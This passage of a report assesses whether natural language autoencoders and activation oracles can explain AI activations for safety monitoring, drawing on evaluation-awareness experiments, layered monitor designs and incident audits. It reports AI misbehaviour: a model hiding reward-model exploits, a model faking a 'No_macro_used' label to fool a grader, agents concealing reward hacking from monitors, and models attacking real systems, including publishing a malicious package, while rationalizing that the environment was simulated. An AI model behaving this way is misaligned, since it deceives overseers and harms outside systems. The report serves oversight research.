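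There is a hint that the ability is real, because the reconstructor did slightly better when a change made a claim false than when one word was replaced mechanically, without checking that the change falsified a claim. Mechanical replacement gave results between 48% and 51% for six ways of choosing the word. But when the reconstructor had to match an explanation to its conversation's activation from among 40, it was right 94.9% of the time for false explanations and 95.0% for the originals. A good reconstruction is therefore strong evidence that the text describes that particular activation, but very weak evidence that any one claim in it is true.

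The result needs some caution because it comes from a single author's draft and one NLA, and the experiment tested only claims about the conversation. The experiment also assumes that the original explanation is true, although Lek and colleagues found that over 90% of the checkable claims from the released NLA for this target model were unsupported or contradicted. If "trademark" was made up, the experiment compared two false claims and there was no right answer. This could have pulled the score towards 50%. For example, if half the claims had been false before they were altered, an overall score of 60% would mean about 70% on the claims that were true.

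In another respect, the experiment favored the NLA. The reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer, and its choices were compared with the real activation. An operator can't interpret that activation, so she would have only the text.

### How false claims survive training

Measurements from the same experiment show why reconstruction barely punishes a false claim. The reconstruction of an original explanation already missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost at right angles to the existing error. If we treat these angles as the sides of a right-angled triangle, the new error is

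√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The false word therefore makes the reconstruction about 0.06 degrees worse, which is also the average the experiment found for rival explanations with one false claim. Substituting the explanation of a different conversation makes it about 24 degrees worse. Even a light paraphrase that keeps every claim true makes it 1.78 degrees worse, about thirty times the effect of the false word. A verbalizer in training would gain far more from finding the wording its reconstructor handles best than from getting one fact right.

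*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner deliberately used implausible descriptions for an NLA's warm start. At the end of training, its FVE was 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an ordinary NLA, but a judge found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary one. Training had hardly corrected the bad start, and it had lowered the ordinary NLA's share of plausible claims, which was 21% before reinforcement learning began. Plausibility is only a rough stand-in for truth, but these results are hard to explain if good reconstruction requires true statements.

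Lek and colleagues found that the usual reward can also miss *true* information. The reconstructor has to commit to a single guess. For vectors of length 1, the lowest average squared error it can reach is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the text. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A text that correctly narrows this to "left or right" has ruled out half the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the lowest error is 2, exactly as it would be with no text. The verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

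Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewards the explanation for helping remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be either "up" or "right", the statement "left or right" is now enough to identify the answer as "right". Compared with NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained in the usual way, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, a Swiss open model. The explanations stayed about as useful. This is a real improvement, but most of the checkable claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may also favour unsupported wording.

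### Claims about what the model believes

We can't assume that error rates for claims about the conversation also apply to claims about the model's beliefs. A verbalizer might describe a belief more accurately than a detail such as a brand of lock, if the activation encodes the belief more distinctly, or it might do worse. Bazzani and Mossing tested a reward for true claims, but it doesn't help here because it doesn't cover claims about the model's inner state. It may even make explanations look more reliable than they are, since it corrects only the claims that can be checked.

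The best available method comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. Nobody can observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, so an experimenter can instead change something that ought to make the belief stronger or weaker, and check whether the NLA's explanations change in the same direction.

For each transcript, the researchers chose 50 tokens at random from the model's responses and generated an explanation for each. Another language model graded whether each explanation showed awareness of a test, and they counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its explanations did. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand. The researchers then tried three manipulations on Opus 4.6.

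- They compared tests with real use. Of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the measure flagged two, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never once mentioned a test in writing.
- They steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they steered towards the direction and fell when they steered away from it. This included evaluations on which the model never mentioned a test.
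- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. A multiple-choice chemistry problem, for example, became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Each result on its own has another possible explanation. Test prompts differ from ordinary requests, and rewriting a prompt changes its words, so text inversion could explain much of the difference in those two comparisons. Steering doesn't change the prompt, but the steering vector came from prompts about testing, so the NLA may have detected the vector rather than a belief. Explaining all three results this way is harder, so together they are good evidence that NLAs can detect something related to evaluation awareness that the model doesn't write down.

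The grader also accepted some explanations that only named a benchmark, such as one that mentioned the "swebench task format". A model can recognise a well-known set of programming problems without concluding anything about who is asking. Saying that the model recognises a problem is therefore a different claim from saying that it believes it is being tested, and an operator would respond to the two claims differently.

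### Why a measured 20% is not a 20% belief

In one evaluation, the NLA missed some cases where the model had written that it might be in a test. The evaluation checks whether the model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test, but the NLA measure flagged fewer of these transcripts than a simple reading of the text did.

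Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the passage about the test. But they found that explanations of tokens right next to that passage didn't mention a test either. Sampling more tokens might therefore not be enough, and an explanation that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model's internal state didn't represent the possibility of one.

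Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their measure isn't calibrated. A measure is calibrated if its numbers match real frequencies or degrees of belief. If it flags 20% of transcripts, this doesn't mean that the model gives a 20% probability to being tested, or that it believes so in a fifth of cases. One reason is the rule that a single explanation is enough. Suppose each explanation has a 1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, independently of the others. With 50 explanations, the chance that at least one of them does so is

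1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

With 200 explanations it would be 0.87 for the same model. If the chance of a mistake were 0.1%, 50 explanations would give only 0.05. The choice of 50 was arbitrary, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, so the percentages are meaningful only when compared with others obtained in the same way. They recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions.

So for the lock request, a single explanation mentioning a safety test doesn't establish that the model suspected one. The operator could learn more by running the NLA on a few dozen similar requests from real users and a few dozen obviously artificial ones. If the explanations mentioned tests equally often in both groups, she should disregard the mention in her alert.

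### Catching a model that has made something up

Bazzani and Mossing tested a case where the experimenter knows more about what the model ought to believe. They gave Qwen3-8B office tasks, such as looking up a reference number, that were impossible because a tool was broken. They kept only the tasks, at most 62, in which the model reliably invented an answer without admitting it. The NLA then described activations from the invented part, and a judge checked the description for signs that the model knew the answer was false. One description mentioned "mock license records".

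On transcripts where the model had invented nothing, the judge found such signs only about 1% of the time. A positive result is therefore much more informative than a claim that appears in every explanation. However, results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use the test to compare NLAs. The test also doesn't rule out text inversion. The transcript shows that the model never obtained the information, so a verbalizer that recovered that fact could describe the records as fake even if the model didn't represent them that way.

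Descriptions of an average over many tokens revealed inventions more often than descriptions of a single token, as long as the average stayed within the invented passage. For the secret words in Taboo, descriptions of a single token were more revealing, because the clue was concentrated at the start of the model's turn. Nobody knows which kind of description would better reveal a reason for harmful compliance.

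### Asking an oracle why the assistant answered

With an activation oracle, the operator can ask why the assistant answered as it did, but the result depends partly on her wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found shifts of about 10% from changes as simple as replacing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"

An operator may also find it hard to tell when an oracle has invented a reason, such as the memorable brand name in the electronic locks case. She can check a claim like "the user mentions a Yale lock" against the request, but a false reason may contain nothing she can look up.

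Wording mattered even more in *Committed Before Reasoning*. The activations included the tokens where the model had already written its recommendation, so the oracle only had to report it. But the oracle nearly always failed when asked the original question, "What answer is this model going to give?", and was right in 7 of 16 cases when asked "What is the model recommending?" A closed question that listed the possible answers worked best, perhaps because the oracle had been trained on many yes/no questions and few that asked it to predict an answer. An operator who used only the original question would have wrongly concluded that the model had usually not settled on an answer.

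Asking an oracle how confident it was gave no useful information in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Galke Poech, 2026), which compared five ways to measure confidence on four oracles whose task was to name a secret word. In one example, an oracle claimed 100% confidence in each of two answers. The probability an oracle gave to the answer word was a much better guide after Galke Poech rescaled it using labelled examples.

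Those labels exist for secret words but not for a model's reasons. The operator can at least ask each question in several wordings, including one that suggests the opposite answer. If the oracle answers "yes" both when asked whether the model took the user for a locksmith and when asked whether it took him for a burglar, she has learned nothing about the model. Even an answer that stays the same across wordings could be wrong, since the oracle may be unable to detect the trait in question. A "no" therefore still needs a positive control for each wording.

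### Reading an explanation of the lock request

These results suggest how an operator should read the NLA's text about "crime fiction", a "Yale lock" and a suspected safety test.

- "Crime fiction" is a theme. If it appears at several neighbouring tokens, it is probably right, and she can confirm it by reading the request.
- "Yale lock" is a detail, and details are often wrong. If the request doesn't mention a Yale lock, she should ignore that claim but needn't throw out the whole explanation, because accurate themes and invented details often occur together.
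- The suspicion of a test is a lead to follow up. A mention at one token isn't enough, and neither is a good reconstruction score, which could be just as good if the text claimed the reverse.
- If the text added that the model was complying *because* it suspected a test, she would need an intervention to check the cause, even if the suspicion was real.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues established the advice about themes and repetition only for claims about the text. Applying it to beliefs also seems sensible, but nobody has shown that a belief mentioned at ten tokens is more likely to be real than one mentioned at one token. A verbalizer that had learned to associate crime stories with suspicion could mention suspicion throughout, even if the model wasn't suspicious.

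### The missing test of truth for harmful compliance

None of these studies measured how often a verbalizer is right about why a model complied with a harmful request. Lek and colleagues came closest. For 248 real chatbot conversations, a judge predicted from the NLA's explanation alone whether the model answered, refused or asked for clarification. The F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was between 83 and 84 for three of the released NLAs and 65 for the Llama-3.3-70B NLA.

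The explanations therefore contain a good deal of information about what the model was going to do. But the activation came from the first token of the response, which in a refusal may already be a word such as "Sorry". The test also covered ordinary conversations, and its questions were about the outcome, which a compliance probe already predicts. An explanation could state the outcome correctly but give a false reason for it.

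A better test could use the two sorts of persuasive jailbreak that Zhao and colleagues found, those where the model registers the harm and those where it doesn't. A team would collect both sorts and confirm the difference with both the harmfulness score and the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" A verbalizer would then explain an activation from each case. A reader who sees only the explanation would choose between two accounts that differ only in whether the model registered the harm.

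The team would need to match the two groups for topic and wording, so that the reader couldn't succeed by recognising the kind of jailbreak. It should also count how often the explanation clearly supported the wrong account, because an operator would act on those errors. If the reader was right only 60% of the time, as in the experiment with "trademark" and "copyright", the operator would choose the wrong repair 40% of the time.

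## What operators can do with such explanations

A description that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if somebody checks it before acting on it. Whether it is practical for an operator to generate and check descriptions depends on how many alarms she gets and what she plans to do about them. Several developers already run activation monitors on real traffic, so we can see where operators might use written explanations.

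### Monitors already in service

Most of these systems are cascades. A probe that uses little compute examines all the traffic, and a slower reviewer examines only what the probe flags. By January 2026, Google DeepMind had a cascade for its Gemini language models, and Anthropic had one for Claude. In both, the next reviewer after the probe is a language-model classifier that reads the conversation itself. Neither company has publicly described giving that classifier any text about the activations.

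OpenAI has explained more about what happens after the first alarm. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that the company was introducing activation classifiers that check every token a model generates. OpenAI described the expanded system in a post on October 29, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* lists its four layers. The system looks for AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) that deceive people, act without authorisation or manipulate tests.

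| Layer | Reviewer | What the reviewer examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Patterns in the model's activations |
| 1 | A language model | The agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's full history, and evidence it gathers by running code |
| 3 | An automated investigation, which can alert a person | Network logs, system records and information from earlier incidents |

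The probes help decide which cases go forward, but the later reviewers work from the conversation and other records. Neither of two accounts of the post, NDTV Profit's and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, mentions putting the activations into words. Some of the most sensitive work, including OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning, is sent straight to the language model, without the probes.

High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's staff within 15 minutes. In September, the system flagged a model that had reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. An explanation for such an alert would have to be ready within minutes and short enough to read quickly. For some outside customers, the system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, but it doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's human reviewers.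 The person who reads an explanation may therefore be the user whose request caused the alert.

### What the text would cost

Suppose a company handles one million conversations, and in 0.1% of them the model would give harmful help. The company's probe catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- The probe raises 1,000 × 0.90 = 900 correct alarms.
- It also raises 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 false ones.
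- The total is 10,890 alarms, of which about 8%, or one in twelve, are real.

An NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation. If the company explained 50 activations for every alarm, the cost could reach

10,890 × 50 × 500 ≈ 272 million tokens

About 250 million of those tokens would describe false alarms. The text for a single alarm could run to 25,000 tokens, or roughly 19,000 words, which would take a person over an hour to read. In practice, another language model would have to condense it, and that model could introduce mistakes.

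Explaining every token would require far more text. If the average conversation had 1,000 tokens, the million conversations would need up to 500 billion tokens of explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rule out using NLAs on every token of a model's training run for this reason. They also consider it impractical to explain every token of a single transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

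Explaining the alarms takes far fewer tokens if a language model reviews them first. If it kept 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 95% of the false ones, about 810 real and 500 false alarms would remain, so roughly six in ten would be real. Explaining ten activations for each would take at most 6.5 million tokens. An operator could also have an oracle answer one yes/no question per alarm at an earlier stage. The answer needs only a token or so, although the oracle would still have to process the question and the saved activations.

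The probe's score is available almost as soon as the target model has processed the request, but an NLA takes longer because it has to write its explanation one token at a time. Unless the company makes the user wait, the target model may have written much of its answer before the explanation is finished. The explanations are therefore best suited to alerts that survive a second review and to investigations that don't require an immediate decision.

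Explanations also can't help with harmful conversations that never raise an alarm. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic its probes don't flag to the next reviewer because, according to Diario TI, it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In the example above, this would add about 49,000 conversations, including perhaps five of the 100 harmful ones the probe missed. Explaining all of these would cost several times as much as explaining the alarms.

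### Tracing a fault to the training data

An investigation involves fewer conversations than routine monitoring, so the cost of generating the text matters less. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian after the user mentioned vodka. The word probably didn't cause the switch, because the NLA explanations mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

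They then counted references to languages in the explanations for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The explanations persistently mentioned the language the model would switch to, starting well before the switch, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. A verbalizer that mentioned foreign languages at random would have mentioned the wrong ones about as often as the right one.

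This apparent fixation on the user's native language led the team to the faulty training examples, which paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The NLA guided the search, but the discovery didn't depend on the NLA being reliable, because anyone could check the examples by reading them. To confirm that the examples caused the behaviour, the team would have to train a version of the model without them.

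An operator could investigate the lock request in a similar way. If the explanations for fifty similar alerts mentioned fiction but rarely other disguises, she could search the training data for stories in which the assistant supplied working instructions.

NLAs can also suggest that the fault lies in how training scores the model. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to avoid macros (stored sequences of commands) but used one anyway, then added a variable called "No_macro_used" to its script and set it to "True". The NLA explanations described this as a trick to mislead the grader. The script alone showed that the label was false, but the explanations suggested why the model had added it. A developer could then check whether the grader rewarded such labels.

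### An audit with and without NLAs

Those cases can't show how often NLAs help, because researchers are more likely to write up investigations that worked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they knew the right answer. They investigated the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

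The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the target knew its odd habits exploited known flaws in reward models. The success rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

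| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|
| None | The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% without an NLA |
| The pretraining text, which contained the invented study | No benefit |
| All the training data | A higher success rate |

The NLA didn't help auditors who had the pretraining text, because they often searched it for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the NLA almost a distraction here. Auditors with all the training data did worse than those with only the pretraining text, because they assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched there.

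The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found. It mainly helped the auditor connect habits it had already noticed, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, to the reason behind them. The sparse autoencoder found features for individual habits but not for their shared reason, and it didn't reliably raise the success rate in any condition.

This is the best evidence that NLA text helps an investigator, but some of the conditions favoured the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for flaws in reward models. An operator investigating a new fault wouldn't know which layer to choose, and NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. The team also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable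 because the old rule undervalued such evidence, but it was likely to help auditors with an NLA most.

Even with this help, the auditor failed in at least 85% of runs when it had no access to the training data. The experimenters had also planted the fault by training the model on documents that described it, which may have made it easier for an NLA to name. The reason a model complies with the lock request may not appear in any document. Anthropic calls the experiment a toy model and interprets the results cautiously.

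### Investigating real incidents

Anthropic has also used NLAs in assessing four incidents in which Claude models got into other people's computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the investigators wanted to know whether its internal state was consistent with this.

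The written reasoning mentioned a simulation in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA's text indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding reasoning showed no doubt that it was simulated. The T-lens is a simpler tool that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. It detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences that didn't.

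Anthropic regards these results alone as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down. Text inversion could account for some of the 19%. The model had been receiving pages from the real internet, and a verbalizer that recovered their content might describe them as real even if the model hadn't reached that conclusion. It would help to know how often the same NLA describes a properly isolated test as real.

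The investigators also looked for signs that the model was making excuses by stopping the transcript at many points and asking Mythos 5 about its situation. In 2,430 answers, the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, and the NLA repeatedly described rationalization in 103 of them (4%). But Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may only describe that argument.

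The investigators ran a partial control on an unreleased research model involved in another incident. Of the 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target but then continued with the task, 10 produced the same signal. They found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference makes it less likely that the NLA mentions rationalization at random. It doesn't rule out Anthropic's innocent interpretation, because the model had to argue for continuing only in the answers where it continued.

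The investigators got clearer results by editing a transcript, letting the model continue from that point and counting what it did. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. In replays, the model went on to engage with the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years left the figure at about 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered it to about 23%, and a stronger note from the user brought it to zero. The attack therefore seemed to depend on whether the model thought it had permission, with little effect from whether the company was real. A developer could use that result to choose a fix without any text from a verbalizer.

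Anthropic puts the most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less certain about edited transcripts and interpretability tools. But in July, relying on the written reasoning, Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic later concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed.

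Investigations like these are becoming a larger part of interpretability research. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitoring misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models may reveal less in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. If this continues, operators will be able to answer fewer questions from transcripts and will have more use for verbalizers, but the verbalizers' claims won't become more accurate as a result.

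### What each use requires

An operator might use the explanation to sort alarms, find the fault behind them, or justify blocking an answer or reporting a user. These uses need different evidence, mainly because mistakes are more harmful in some than in others.

Sorting alarms requires the least accuracy from the explanations, which don't have to be right about every alarm as long as they help reviewers reach more of the real cases. If reviewers have time for 1,000 of the 10,890 alarms, a random selection would contain about 83 real cases. If the explanations helped them choose 1,000 alarms that included 300 real cases, they would be useful even if many of their details were false. The company could measure this on past alarms whose outcomes it knew. It should also compare the explanations with a second probe and with a language model that reads the transcript, since either might do as well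 for less money.

The main danger in sorting alerts is that a reassuring description leads someone to close a real case. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An NLA that described the lock request as "ordinary crime fiction" could similarly mislead a reviewer. Lek and colleagues' judge also did much worse than guessing when it relied on an explanation of the wrong text. The monitors and the judge were language models, but people may make the same mistake, especially with hundreds of alerts to review. A sensible rule would let reviewers use an explanation to move an alert up the queue but never to close it.

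A single explanation only suggests what the fault might be. To find it, a developer should look for the same reason across many alerts, check that it is rarer in similar conversations that triggered no alert, and then search the training data or test the suspected cause with an intervention. If she skips these steps, she might retrain the model on fictional break-ins when the real problem is that it complies with users who claim to be locksmiths. The training would be wasted and the fault would remain.

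Operators should also be careful about using the explanations as a training signal. OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting flaws in their rewards while hiding this from their written reasoning. It therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, so that models don't gain by concealing misconduct. If a developer lowered the reward whenever a verbalizer mentioned harm, the model might similarly learn to produce activations that the verbalizer described as harmless.

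Blocking an answer or reporting a user requires the strongest evidence, and a description of activations is mostly the wrong kind of evidence. A company can justify a block with the request, the answer and its monitor's measured error rates. In the example above, if the company blocks answers on the probe's alarm alone, about eleven of every twelve blocks will be mistaken. Adding a fluent explanation to each block wouldn't change that figure, but it might make the decisions look better justified than they are.

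An operator's report about a user should rest on what the user wrote and did, and a person should review it. Even an accurate statement that the model represented the user as a burglar describes only the model, which may have misjudged him. The user can dispute a quotation from his own messages more easily than a claim about activations, which he can't inspect.

### A sample alert

The following alert for the lock request keeps the different kinds of evidence apart. All the figures are invented.

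| Part of the alert | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | The compliance probe gave 0.93 at the last token of the request, and the threshold is 0.80. A language model that read the conversation also flagged it. About six in ten alerts that reach this stage are real. |
| Description, written by an NLA and not verified | The NLA described each of the last ten tokens of the request. "Crime fiction" appears in nine descriptions, "a Yale lock" in one and "the model suspects a safety test" in one. |
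| Checks made | The request does ask for a story about entering a neighbour's house, with accurate detail about the lock. It doesn't mention a Yale lock. A separate probe for harm fires on the request. In testing, that probe caught 90% of requests involving break-ins and wrongly fired on 3% of harmless stories. The NLA mentions safety tests about as often on ordinary requests for stories. |
| Unknown | Nobody has tested whether the fictional frame caused the model to comply. Nobody has checked whether the model took the user for a locksmith. The activations can't show whether the user plans to break in. |
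| Action | Hold the answer and offer a version of the scene without usable instructions. Add the case to the file of alerts involving fiction. Do not report the user. |

The operator could have summed up the case as "The model knowingly helped a burglar because he called it fiction." That sentence is easier to read than the table, but it assumes the user is a burglar and states a cause that nobody has tested. "Knowingly" is also too strong, because the harm probe shows at most that the model registered the harm.
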